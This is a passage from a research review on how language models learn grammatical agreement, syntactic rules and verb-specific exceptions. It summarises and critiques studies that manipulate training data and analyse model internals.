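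The circuit generalized less well to changes in what came before the verb. When Yao and colleagues added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the figure dropped to 42%. The model still strongly preferred the right verb form, so it must have used other parts of the network. Like BERT, then, Pythia-1B is sensitive to the words next to the verb, but in Pythia-1B these words affect which parts of the network produce the answer, not whether the answer is right.

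*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) found that, in seven open-weight models, subject-verb agreement relies on many of the same units as agreement between words like "these" and their nouns. Learning agreement as a list of noun-verb pairs would not explain this overlap.

### Nouns learned from pictures

Ordinary text gives many clues to a noun's number (singular or plural), such as "is", "these" and "several". A model that has never seen "strategist" with "analyzes" has probably seen it with "is". Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, removed these clues by teaching models new nouns whose number was visible only in pictures.

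The researchers used two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts images as well as text, with 2 and 4 billion parameters. They added two new tokens, "[wug]" and "[wugs]". The model processes each token as a single unit, without access to its spelling, so it can't use the "-s". Each token has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. The researchers set the starting values at random around the average embedding of 28 singular nouns and their plurals.

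The training pictures showed an imaginary furry animal, alone in five pictures and with a second one in another five. The captions differed only in the word itself, as in "Look at the [wug]" and "Look at the [wugs]". Only the embeddings of the two words could change during training. For comparison, the researchers also taught the words without pictures, through sentences that revealed their number, such as "Several [wugs]". Each word had 15 training examples in each condition, and the researchers repeated the training from 50 random starting points.

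The text-only test had 2,800 minimal pairs, with up to three attractors between the new noun and the verb. Both models scored above chance for every number of attractors, whether they had learned the words from pictures or from sentences. They did worse than with real nouns, and accuracy fell as attractors were added. The smaller model averaged 74.4% after learning from pictures of the animal, 67.4% from pictures of a different imaginary creature and 69.5% from pictures of pink blobs on a white background.

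This happened through changes in the new words' embeddings. Singular and plural nouns occupy different regions of Qwen3-VL's embedding space, and training moved "[wug]" toward the singular region and "[wugs]" toward the plural one. They moved further when the model learned them from pictures than when it learned them from sentences. Before adding the new nouns, Studdiford and Misra also used four methods to find changes to the model's internal activity that would switch its choice of verb form for real nouns. The same changes generally worked for the new nouns, and how the model had learned them made no significant difference on average.

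The experiment rules out the possibility that the model learned the new nouns' number from the words around them in text. Co-occurrence could still have played a part, because the model had learned from captions of ordinary pictures that "dogs" goes with pictures of two dogs and with the word "are". It presumably already predicted plural nouns after pictures of two animals, so learning to predict "[wugs]" there moved the new word's embedding toward those of other plurals. Qwen3-VL uses the same embedding to predict a word and to read it, so "[wugs]" would then behave like a plural in text too. This transfer might not happen in models with separate embeddings for the two purposes, which Studdiford and Misra leave to future work.

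The study is also limited because it used few pictures, tested only English and included only two fairly small models from one family. Even so, it gives good evidence that a model can choose verb forms for a noun it has never seen beside a verb, once it has placed that noun in the right category. The account of abstract rules with imperfect input predicts this, and the remaining errors could come from incomplete classification.

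### Words as wholes and as members of a category

If a new noun can join an existing category, a familiar word might be represented simply as the word plus its category. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested this with words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They divided a model's average representation of a word in a given class into four parts:

representation(word, class) = overall average + word part + class part + combination part

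The word part is what "walk" has in common across its uses as a noun and a verb. The class part is what all verbs share. The combination part is whatever remains, which is specific to "walk" as a verb. It would be zero if models built "walk" as a verb entirely from the word and the class.

The researchers examined 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. They used three sizes of Pythia and three models trained on BabyLM text. To keep chance differences between sentences from inflating the results, they divided the sentences into two halves and counted only what the halves had in common. The table gives the range across the six models at the final layer:

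| Share (%) | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word part | 66–85 | 83–90 |
| Class part | 5–10 | 4–8 |
| Combination part | 10–24 | 5–9 |

These percentages leave out the influence of the surrounding sentence, which accounts for over half of the variation in a word's representation. The combination part also contains information about the class. After removing the word part and the direction shared by all verbs, the researchers trained a probe to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model of each family, the probe was right 90% and 94% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These models therefore represent "walk" as a verb partly in a way shared by all verbs and partly in a way specific to "walk".

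Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, including some in which no word behaved unusually in any of its classes. Even on those languages, 45% of the standard networks developed a detectable combination part, compared with about 5% expected from false alarms. The combination part was usually very small. Some word-specific knowledge may therefore be a by-product of how neural networks learn.

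Usage-based linguists would expect frequency to increase this kind of storage, and in people it apparently does. In an earlier paper, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (2026), Houghton, Zhou and others cite evidence that people follow general preferences, such as putting the shorter word first, when they order uncommon pairs of words joined by "and", but that the order they use for common pairs depends on the particular pair.

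Houghton and colleagues did not measure or vary word frequency in *Everyone Was Right*, so the study cannot show whether frequency has the same effect in models. The Pythia models were trained on about 100 times as much text as the BabyLM models, and their combination part for nouns and verbs was about twice as large (23–24% compared with 10–12%). One would expect this if more experience of a word led to more storage, but the two families also learned from different kinds of text. Comparing common and rare words within one model would be a better test. The study also looked at word class and grammatical role rather than grammatical number, which may behave differently.

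### What success on an unseen pair proves

A learner with no rule might still get an unseen pair right by comparing similar words, but this depends on what it treats as similar. Suppose a learner has never seen "strategist" with any form of "analyze". It has seen "economist" with "analyzes" 40 times and "strategists" with "analyze" 40 times, and it weights each count by how similar that noun is to "strategist". The similarities here are invented:

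| | Similarity of "economist" | Similarity of "strategists" | Score for "analyzes" | Score for "analyze" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of topic only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 | 32 |
| Similarity that also reflects number | 0.7 | 0.3 | 28 | 12 |

If the learner compares words only by topic, its closest match is the plural of the same noun, and it picks the wrong verb form. If its measure of similarity includes number, it picks the right one, but then it has learned something about number that applies to nouns in general, and it's not clear how this differs from having a category. Studdiford and Misra make a related point about Ambridge's proposal that people store only examples. Critics asked how a learner would decide which examples were similar, and the separation of singular and plural nouns in Qwen3-VL is one possible answer.

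Accuracy alone is unlikely to show whether a model has learned a general rule. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that simulated learners that memorize each verb separately can appear to have learned verb classes. Word associations also do not necessarily compete with a general rule. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) proposes that familiar pairs like "the dog barked" help a learner work out which noun is the subject.

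A more decisive test would use a word that resembles nothing the model knows. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tried this with the passive. They taught people and models an invented verb in active sentences such as "The _ has always blorked the _". In one experiment, only white things could blork and only red things could be blorked, a restriction that no known English verb has. They then tested whether learners who had never seen the verb in the passive would put the nouns in the right places in "The _ has always been blorked by the _".

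The 40 people in this experiment showed no reliable difference between active and passive sentences. The same was true of another 40 people in an experiment with buildings as subjects and vehicles as objects, a combination that fits a few uncommon verbs like "shelter". All the models, including BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, were less accurate on the passive in both experiments. But when the subjects were people and the objects were drinks, as with "drink" or "sip", BERT did equally well on the active and passive, and Llama did better on the passive. Wilson and Frank conclude that the models extend a verb to the passive by analogy with verbs of similar meaning, while people can do so from grammatical form alone.

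The comparison between people and models is not entirely even. Wilson and Frank excluded 16 of the 56 people in the first experiment and 22 of the 62 in the second, mostly for failing to learn the active pattern. The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and their extra training on active sentences could change more than how they handled the new verb. GPT-2 and Pythia also did worse on the passive with people and drinks, so a lack of similar verbs cannot be their only difficulty.

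Still, BERT's and Llama's results are easier to explain by analogy than by a general rule, because a general rule should apply whether or not anything similar to "blork" already exists. An equivalent test for agreement is hard to construct, since a new noun has to be singular or plural and the model already knows thousands of each.

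## How the mix of training sentences decides which rule is learned

A model that chooses the right verb form after an unfamiliar noun has learned something general about agreement, but not necessarily the right rule. It might make the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun before it. Linguists call the first rule hierarchical because it depends on how words group into phrases, and the second linear because it depends only on word order. The two rules give different results only in sentences with an attractor, such as "The dogs in the park bark". Most sentences fit both rules, so which one a model learns depends partly on what else is in its training text.

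### Training without the deciding sentences

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) filtered English Wikipedia to remove sentences that could distinguish the two rules. They took out every sentence with a noun phrase between subject and verb, and sentences with deeply nested clauses. They then trained a small GPT-2 on the remaining text in two stages of 50 million tokens each. It chose the right verb form in only 56.0% of test pairs, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 61.5% when about half of the first-stage sentences were of the removed kind, even though the second stage still contained none.

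The gain nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced every token with a new one for the second stage, which kept the language the same but made its whole vocabulary unfamiliar to the model. Keeping just 1,000 tokens unchanged restored the gain. Evidently, this model could apply what it had learned about agreement only when some of the words were familiar. The result may not apply to ordinary training, because the researchers froze most of the network during the second stage.

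A small number of deciding sentences can be enough for a model to learn the hierarchical rule. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) reports that small models at first tended to follow the linear rule and scored below chance. They gradually moved to the hierarchical rule once deciding sentences made up roughly 0.5% of the training examples.

### Word pairs as a clue to the subject

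Training text can contain clues about which noun a verb agrees with, even if no sentence in it settles the question. In "The dog on the couch barks", both nouns are singular, so the verb form does not show which one it agrees with. But in other sentences, "barks" occurs often with "dog" and not with "couch". In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Claire Hobbs and Thomas McCoy propose that a learner can use such pairs to learn where the subject usually appears, and then apply this to words it has never seen together.

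They tested this with two-layer transformers of about 1.6 million parameters, trained on artificial sentences. The vocabulary had 40 nouns and 40 verbs, each with a singular and a plural form. Every form was a single token, so the models could not use the "-s" ending to tell singular from plural. A sentence could have a phrase with "by" or "near" before the subject, after it, or in both places, as in "By the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings". The nouns in each training sentence were either all singular or all plural, so the sentences fitted the subject rule, the nearest-noun rule and a third rule, agreement with the first noun, equally well.

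For each training run, Hobbs and McCoy generated 12,000 different sentences and trained on 80% of them. Each verb could have 30 of the 40 nouns as its subject, and the other ten never appeared in a sentence with it. The share of a verb's r-th most common subject was

share(r) = (1 / r^α) / (1/1^α + 1/2^α + … + 1/30^α)

where α is the Zipf exponent. The nouns after "by" and "near" came from the same 30, but with equal probability. These are the shares that the formula gives for three exponents:

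| Zipf exponent | Commonest subject | Second | Third | Other 27 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 90% |
| 1.4 | 41% | 15% | 9% | 35% |
| 3 | 83% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Here the exponent describes how a verb's occurrences are divided among its subjects, not how common the words in a text are. Each verb appeared most often with a different subject, and all verbs were equally common, so the nouns were about equally common overall regardless of the exponent. The experiment varied the frequency of subject-verb pairs while keeping word frequency nearly constant.

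Hobbs and McCoy raised the exponent from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, with ten training runs at each value. They also tried an extreme case in which each verb had only one subject. They gave every model four tests of 1,000 minimal pairs. Each test sentence had three nouns, with the subject in the middle. The tests differed in whether the verb had occurred with these nouns in training, and in whether the other two nouns had the same number as the subject.

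| Nouns seen with this verb? | Number of the other nouns | Low exponent | Exponent near 1.4 | High exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Same as subject | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| No | Same as subject | High | High, starting to fall | Lower |
| Yes | Different from subject | Poor | High | Near 100% |
| No | Different from subject | Poor | Near-perfect | Poor |

The first test only checks that the models learned their training data. The second requires them to extend agreement to new pairs, but any of the three rules gives the right answer. The third requires the subject rule, but with familiar pairs, as in "By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades", where both plural nouns would take "trade". The fourth requires the subject rule with new pairs, and the models passed it reliably only at intermediate exponents.

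With an exponent of 0, nothing in the training data distinguishes the subject from the other nouns, because all of them come from the same pool with the same probabilities. With an exponent of 1.4, a verb's favorite noun is the subject in 41% of the verb's sentences but fills any other given noun position in only 3.3%, so it is about 12 times as likely to appear in the subject position. With an exponent of 3, it is 25 times as likely, which makes the subject even easier to find.

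Highly predictable pairs cause a different problem, which is that they make it harder for a model to generalize to new subjects. To choose a verb for a new subject, a model has to treat all singular nouns as one class and all plural nouns as another, which is easiest when the nouns in a class occur with many of the same verbs. Each verb form occurs in about 120 training sentences. By a rough calculation from the formula, those sentences would contain about 20 different subjects with an exponent of 1.4 but only six or seven with an exponent of 3. With an exponent of 3, a model can do well in training by memorizing a few subjects for each verb, so training does little to make it form the classes. An exponent near 1.4 makes some pairs common enough to reveal the subject and leaves enough variety for the model to generalize.

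However, the subject is unusually easy to identify in this artificial grammar because it is always the one noun without "by" or "near" in front of it. A model could pass every test by learning only this pattern. The experiment shows that word pairs can lead a model to the right noun, but not that the model represents phrases in the way a hierarchical rule requires.

#### The exponent in speech to children

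Hobbs and McCoy next estimated the exponent in CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. They extracted 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from 4.7 million utterances addressed to English-speaking children up to the age of eight. They ranked the subjects of each of the 100 most frequent verbs by frequency, then averaged the shares at each rank across the verbs. The best-fitting exponent was 1.43 overall, 1.46 in speech to children under one, and about 1.25 in speech to the oldest children.

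Hobbs and McCoy warn against drawing strong conclusions from the striking match with 1.4. Their artificial sentences had a tiny vocabulary and probably too many phrases before the verb. They also had no past-tense verbs, most of which do not show number in English. Simulations can show that a strategy would work, but not that children use it. Hobbs and McCoy also note that children, and models trained on speech to children, make more errors with attractors than the favorable exponent would suggest.

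Another reason for caution is that the CHILDES count appears to include pronouns. In the artificial data, the pairs were informative because each verb had a different most common subject. In CHILDES, words like "you" and "I" are probably among the most common subjects of many verbs. If so, the distribution could be just as steep without helping a learner much to work out which noun belongs to which verb. A better comparison would measure how much more strongly each verb predicts its own subjects than it predicts other nouns in the sentence.

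### Sentence structure and unstable training

The structure of the training sentences also affects which rule a model learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied this with two tasks in an artificial language of 72 words. They repeated most experiments 50 times with different random starting points.

In one task, the model changes a sentence from past to present and must choose the right verb form, so "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" becomes "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles". In the other, it turns a statement into a question. The statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" has two auxiliary verbs, "doesn't" and "does". The hierarchical rule moves the one in the main clause, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule moves the first one, which gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training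 examples for both tasks fitted both rules, and only the test examples distinguished between them.

The important factor was center embedding, in which one clause interrupts another, as "that unlock the cabinets" does in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". Including such sentences among the training questions would have given away the answer, so Qin and colleagues put them in a separate exercise where the model only copied statements. Without center-embedded statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favored that rule.

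The results for agreement were similar. When 5% of the training sentences had center embedding, most models scored below chance on sentences like the one about the zebra, which means they usually made the verb agree with the nearest noun. As the share rose to 50%, most models learned to make the verb agree with the subject. The training sentences still contained no attractors, because every noun before the verb had the same number. Qin and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical rule is the more efficient solution when clauses of varying length separate subjects from their verbs.

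#### Small changes with large effects

In the question task, small amounts of the less common sentence type had large effects on which rule the models learned. When 99% of the copied statements had no center embedding and 1% did, the models consistently learned the linear rule. Without that 1%, they learned neither rule and scored about as well as random guessing. Adding 1% of simple statements to center-embedded ones made the models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule.

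Mixed training data also made the outcome unpredictable. All the models performed perfectly on sentences like those in training, but in some runs accuracy kept swinging on the test that distinguished the two rules. The runs that settled ended at almost 0% or 100%, and with some mixtures both outcomes occurred among runs on the same data. A single run can therefore be misleading about the effect of a particular mixture. An average can mislead too, since 50% might mean that half the runs learned each rule.

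#### Variety and memorization

Qin and colleagues also varied the number of different sentence structures among the copied statements while keeping the number of statements at 50,000. With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the models learned neither rule. With five to 20, training was often unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned a general rule. They learned the hierarchical rule when the statements were center-embedded, and the linear rule when 99% of the statements were simple and the remaining 1% varied in structure.

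When the copying exercise contained only one structure, the models applied the hierarchical rule to questions based on that structure and on similar ones, but accuracy fell as the structures became less similar to it. This is how a learner that generalizes by analogy with stored examples should behave. Models trained on many structures behaved as the rule account predicts. The same network design can therefore fit either account, depending on its training data, so looking for one account that describes all language models may be a mistake.

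These experiments used a tiny language, and real text always has more than five sentence structures. But some constructions in real text may occur in only a few forms, and a model could handle those by analogy while applying a general rule elsewhere.

### Which kinds of text favor the hierarchical rule

In an influential earlier study, *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) compared natural texts by training models on different kinds of ordinary English, then on 100,000 examples of forming questions or passives. As in Qin and colleagues' experiments, these examples fitted both a hierarchical and a linear rule, so any preference for the hierarchical rule had to come from the models' design or the English text they were first trained on.

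After training on 5 million words of speech to children, the best model moved the correct auxiliary in 73% of the test questions. After about 10 million words of Wikipedia, the same design scored 46%. Models trained on web text or Simple Wikipedia, which is written in plainer English, needed 100 million words to get well above half of the questions right, and models trained on regular Wikipedia needed a billion. Adding the speech to 100 million words of Wikipedia or web text did not help. Adding layers to a model helped more than making each layer wider.

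Mueller and Linzen suggested that models learn sentence structure more efficiently from simpler language, either because it repeats a smaller vocabulary in more contexts or because short sentences have clearer structures. They did not test these explanations separately.

Later work has not supported a general advantage for speech to children. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, trained models on equal amounts of such speech and Wikipedia in three languages. The left-to-right models achieved these scores on subject-verb agreement:

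| Accuracy (%) | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| English | 60 | 71 |
| French | 64 | 80 |
| German | 69 | 81 |

Word frequency could have distorted this comparison. "Smiles", for example, occurs 180 times in the English speech to children but only 19 times in the Wikipedia sample. Padovani and colleagues therefore made a new test using words that occur in both, chosen to range from rare to common. Training on speech to children still gave no advantage.

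The studies may disagree because they tested different things. About 40% of the English utterances to children were questions, and Padovani and colleagues found that speech to children helped mainly with constructions involving questions. That could explain much of Mueller and Linzen's result, although they saw the same ranking of texts for passives. For agreement, Wikipedia has the advantage of longer sentences, which average 25 words, compared with six in speech to children. Longer sentences presumably put more words between subjects and verbs, which fits Qin and colleagues' finding that complex sentences favor the hierarchical rule.

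Even the advantage for questions is now in doubt. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested questions with minimal pairs, without training the models further on examples. Their transformers scored 52% to 56% after training on 10 to 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what children hear and read, and 59% to 61% after training on the same amounts of Wikipedia. The researchers write that the child-oriented text worked better for questions, but these scores show the opposite.

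Deciding sentences made up about 0.2% of the child-oriented text, and removing them did not consistently change the scores on questions. More text of other kinds does seem to help. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%, and the much newer GPT-5.4 scored over 90%. Models therefore have trouble choosing the hierarchical rule for questions mainly when they have little training text.

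### Why common function words help

Function words, such as "the", "of" and "is", mainly show how other words fit together, and they may be especially useful for learning syntax. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) examined texts in 186 languages and found that function words consistently formed a small part of the vocabulary but a much larger share of the running text. These words also appeared next to a narrower range of word types than nouns and verbs did, and usually stood at the edge of a phrase.

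To find out whether these properties help models learn, the researchers altered the function words in English Wikipedia and trained a small GPT-2 on each version. They made the same changes to BLiMP and left out the tests that depend directly on a function word.

| Function words in the training text | All remaining BLiMP tests (%) | Subject-verb agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 116, as in normal English | 72.7 | 68.5 |
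| Merged into 5 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| Split into about 1,200 | 69.7 | 65.6 |
| Moved away from the edges of phrases | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Replaced by one another at random | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| Removed | 60.7 | 54.0 |

Merging function words made each one more common, and splitting them made each one rarer, without changing the total number of function words in the text. Both changes lowered the overall score, although the drop from merging was not quite statistically significant. Yang, Getz and Wilcox conclude that function words need to be common enough to be reliable clues and varied enough to distinguish between grammatical structures.

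Losing variety hurt agreement more than losing frequency did, probably because merging removes evidence about number. If all auxiliary verbs become one word, the model can no longer learn that "dogs" is plural from "dogs are" or "dogs have". The drop may therefore come less from trouble finding the subject than from trouble learning which nouns are singular and which are plural. Random replacement destroys the same evidence and lowers agreement by a similar amount.

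### How uneven frequencies both help and mislead

In these experiments, moderately uneven frequencies helped models learn grammar. Favorite subjects helped Hobbs and McCoy's models learn which noun the verb agrees with, and a limited set of very common function words helped Yang, Getz and Wilcox's models with most areas of syntax. But when Wei and colleagues retrained BERT, an imbalance between how often a verb's two forms appeared caused agreement errors.

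The results are compatible because one imbalance is in which nouns a verb occurs with and the other is in how common each verb form is. If "barks" occurs mostly with "dog", a model can use this to learn which noun matters. But if "bark" is much more common than "barks", the model learns nothing about the subject from this and favors "bark" even where it is wrong. Hobbs and McCoy avoided this second imbalance by making the singular and plural forms of every verb equally common, so their models could benefit from uneven pairs without having to overcome a preference for one form. Ordinary English has both imbalances, so a model might use common pairs to discover the subject rule and still get "barks" wrong because "bark" is more common.

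Hobbs and McCoy's results also suggest that knowledge of particular word pairs can be a step toward learning a general rule, if the pairs are varied enough. Models trained on a completely even mix of pairs failed to find the subject, while models trained on a moderately uneven mix applied the subject rule to pairs they had never seen.

It is not yet clear how much this matters in large models, which see many sentences with attractors and may not need to rely on word pairs. Researchers could test this by retraining models on natural text. They could make subject-verb pairs more or less predictable in one set of models, change the balance between verb forms in another, and change both in a third. If word pairs help models find the subject in natural text, making the pairs completely even should increase errors with attractors, especially in models trained on little text. Changing the balance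 between verb forms should instead affect which form a model prefers, with or without an attractor.

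## How models learn which verbs resist a construction

Subject-verb agreement applies to practically every verb, but other patterns have exceptions that a learner must know for individual verbs. For example, "A boy dropped the cup" can become "The cup was dropped by a boy", but the similar-looking "The meeting lasted one hour" cannot become "One hour was lasted by the meeting". In FreqBLiMP, models were worse at rejecting bad passives when the verbs were rare, which suggests that they need exposure to a verb to learn its restrictions. Several studies have examined what kind of exposure they need.

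### Learning from what nobody says

Leong and Linzen (2026) explain in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* that never having heard "was lasted by" isn't enough to make English speakers reject it. Most people have never heard "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, since "defenestrate" is rare and only about one utterance in ten is passive, but they accept it. A learner must somehow distinguish sentences that are missing because they are ungrammatical from those that are missing by chance, a problem linguists call Baker's paradox. Parents rarely correct children's grammar systematically, and exceptions to the passive can't all be innate because they differ between languages. In Kinyarwanda, for example, one can say the equivalent of "Two buttons are had by the shirt".

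There are two frequency-based explanations for how learners work out which verbs resist a construction. According to entrenchment, the more often a learner hears a verb in other patterns, the more the verb resists a new one. Young children sometimes say things like "She laughed me", meaning that she made me laugh. Every "He laughed" or "She laughed at me" they hear counts as evidence against their version. According to preemption, the evidence comes from a rival pattern with the same meaning. "She made me laugh" counts against "She laughed me" because the speaker could have used either to describe the same event. "He laughed" doesn't count, because it doesn't specify who caused the laughter.

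The absence of a construction is more informative when the verb is common. Suppose that one in ten uses of an ordinary verb is passive. The chance of hearing no passives in n uses is then 0.9ⁿ. After five uses, that is 59%, so a learner who has heard "defenestrate" only five times should conclude nothing from the missing passives. After 100 uses, it is about 0.003%, so a verb that common with no passives is almost certainly an exception. Under entrenchment, all of a verb's uses count as evidence, while under preemption, only those in which the speaker had reason to choose the missing construction count.

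Preemption and entrenchment are hard to tell apart because every sentence that uses a verb in a competing construction also adds to the verb's total frequency. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) note in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* that this overlap has complicated experiments with people, because researchers can't count or change their past exposure to a verb.

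Meaning may also affect which verbs resist the passive. The psychologist Steven Pinker proposed that the passive suits verbs whose action affects something. "Drop" fits because dropping a cup affects the cup, but "last" does not, because a meeting doesn't affect the hour it lasts. In *Is Passive Syntax Semantically Constrained?*, Ambridge and others found that people prefer passives whose verbs describe a stronger effect. But such verbs also occur in the passive more often, so frequency could also explain the preference.

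### Making an ordinary verb rare in the passive

Leong and Linzen first measured how strongly English speakers object to various passives. They analyzed ratings from 60 people, who scored active and passive sentences with 28 verbs from 0 to 100. The passive drop, their term for the difference between the two ratings, averaged 8.9 points for ordinary action verbs like "drop" and "hit", and 61.9 points for "last", "take" and "require" in sentences about duration. It was only 8.4 points for "emit" and similar verbs, although linguists had listed them as exceptions.

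They then trained five small GPT-2 models on 100 million words of web text, roughly as much language as a person encounters by adolescence. For a model, they calculated

passive drop = log P(active sentence) − log P(passive sentence)

The models' passive drops correlated closely with people's across the 28 verbs (0.91, where 1 is a perfect match), so ordinary text contains enough evidence to learn many of these exceptions. A simple model based on three-word sequences reached 0.68. The match was much looser, at 0.42, on an older and noisier set of ratings for 475 verbs. People's ratings correlated only moderately (0.62) with how much more often a verb occurred in the active than in the passive. *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023), an earlier step in this work, reported only correlations of this kind.

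For the new study, they deleted sentences so that an ordinary verb became as rare in the passive as an exceptional one. These are the counts when "drop" imitated "last":

| | Active sentences | Passive sentences | Actives per passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "last" | 723 | 4 | 181 |
| "drop" in the original text | 3,279 | 1,146 | 2.9 |
| "drop" in the altered text | 3,253 | 18 | 181 |

They did this for every combination of four ordinary verbs with "last", "cost" and "resemble", and trained five models on each of the 12 altered texts. The ordinary verb's passive drop rose by 2 to 4 units of log-probability every time, while the drop for other verbs stayed about the same. If the logarithms are natural, the passive became about 7 to 55 times less probable relative to the active.

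However, the altered verbs usually remained far more acceptable in the passive than the verbs they were matched to. Removing over 98% of the passives of "drop" did not make it behave like "last". The ratio of actives to passives is therefore only one of the clues models use.

This experiment also may not demonstrate entrenchment. Entrenchment means that active sentences count as evidence against the passive, but the experiment changed the number of passives and hardly changed the number of actives. A model trained on fewer examples of "was dropped by" will give it a lower probability even if the active sentences have no effect.

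A later experiment in the same study avoids this problem. Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the training text in up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. The more often the verb appeared in the active, the larger its passive drop became. This looks more like entrenchment, but the passive drop can also grow because the active sentence becomes more probable. As the verb became more common, the average scores of test sentences containing it rose, apparently for passives as well as actives. If so, the passive also became more acceptable to the models, but more slowly than the active.

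The two experiments also cannot separate entrenchment from preemption. An active sentence means practically the same thing as its passive, so it is both another use of the verb and a competing alternative to the missing passive. Leong and Linzen mention that learners may treat actives, or phrases like "Two hours were required for the meeting", as alternatives to the passive.

### Changing what a verb seems to mean

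To test the role of meaning, Leong and Linzen gave exceptional verbs the subjects and objects of ordinary ones. They took active sentences with "drop" and replaced the verb with "last", which produced sentences about a pilot who "lasted" a bomb into the water. They deleted an equal number of the original sentences with "last" so its frequency stayed the same. In one version of the text, they replaced 30% of the verb's active sentences that had an object, and in another, 70%. They added no passive sentences.

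The exceptional verbs' passive drop shrank by 1.25 points on average in the first version and 2.53 in the second, compared with less than 0.2 points for unaltered verbs. It shrank consistently for "cost" and "resemble", but not for "last". This may be because "last" usually has no object, as in "benefits that last longer". Replacing 70% of the sentences where it has an object changed only 9% of all its uses, compared with 37% for "cost" and 46% for "resemble".

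The experiment with the invented verb gave the opposite result. Some models were trained on it only in sentences where the action has a strong effect, in place of verbs like "murdered" and "robbed". Others were trained on it only in place of verbs like "bordered" and "heard". If models followed Pinker's principle, the first group should have scored the passive as more acceptable. Instead, their passive drop was slightly larger, though the difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Leong and Linzen count this as support for the role of meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the direction of the effect. The two groups were also tested on different sentences, which may explain part of the difference.

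The two results show that the contexts in which a verb occurs affect how acceptable its passive is to the models, but they do not show that the models have learned Pinker's principle. In the replacement experiment, "cost" may have become more acceptable in the passive just because its new contexts made it resemble "drop", which often appears in the passive.

### Evidence for preemption from sentence comparisons

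*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* argues that models do learn by preemption. The study covers 120 combinations of verbs and constructions. Most concern the choice between "She donated the paintings to the museum" and "She donated the museum the paintings", which is odd although "She gave the museum the paintings" is fine. The researchers tested 14 models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, and calculated for each verb

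difference = average surprisal of the unusual form − average surprisal of the usual form

In the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the difference averaged 2.41 bits per word for verbs like "donate" that strongly favor one form, and 0.33 for verbs like "give" that allow both. The difference also had a correlation of 0.79 with human preferences across 80 verbs.

To separate preemption from entrenchment, the researchers compared 20 verbs that had one dominant rival construction with 20 that had none. The two groups were about equally common, so entrenchment should have affected them equally. The difference was 2.36 bits for verbs with a rival and 0.91 for those without. Across verbs, the difference correlated much more strongly with how dominant the usual form was (0.72, controlling for the verb's total frequency) than with total frequency (0.24, controlling for dominance).

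Finally, they trained the smallest GPT-2 further on 5,000 sentences in which they controlled how often ten verbs appeared in each form:

| Additional training | Change in the difference (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |

The researchers argue that if the model only tracked frequency, the effects in the first and last rows would have been equal and opposite. They think the larger effect of the usual form shows that it suppresses the competing form. They concede that the usual form already had an advantage from the original training, which might also explain the difference.

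Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Preemption requires the unusual sentence itself to become less probable, but the difference in surprisal can grow without that, because the additional training changes the surprisal of the usual form. Suppose the unusual sentence has a surprisal of 8 bits and the usual one 5, a difference of 3. If more examples of the usual form lower its surprisal to 4, the difference grows to 4 bits, although the unusual sentence is as probable as before.

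The objection also seems to apply to the comparison of the two groups of verbs. The researchers counted a verb as having a rival only if one construction made up at least 60% of its relevant uses, so a model should find that construction especially predictable with that verb. The study shows convincingly that models prefer the form they have seen more often with a verb, as BERT did in Wei and colleagues' experiments with more common verb forms. It doesn't show that seeing the common form teaches models to avoid the other one.

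### Removing the rival sentences

Wang and colleagues tested this by retraining models. They used 26 million words of conversation with children, taken from CHILDES, and converted every word to its basic form, so that "laughed" and "laughing" both counted as "laugh". They studied six verbs that normally take no object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". A model trained on the full text correctly preferred "Tommy make Mary laugh" to "Tommy laugh Mary", and the reverse for verbs like "hit".

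They then made two altered texts for each verb. They removed all the rival sentences, such as "She made me laugh", from one text and an equal number of the verb's other uses, such as "He laughed", from the other. For "laugh", they removed 99 of its 1,781 uses from each text. The verb was equally common in both texts, so any difference between the models trained on them had to come from the kind of sentence removed.

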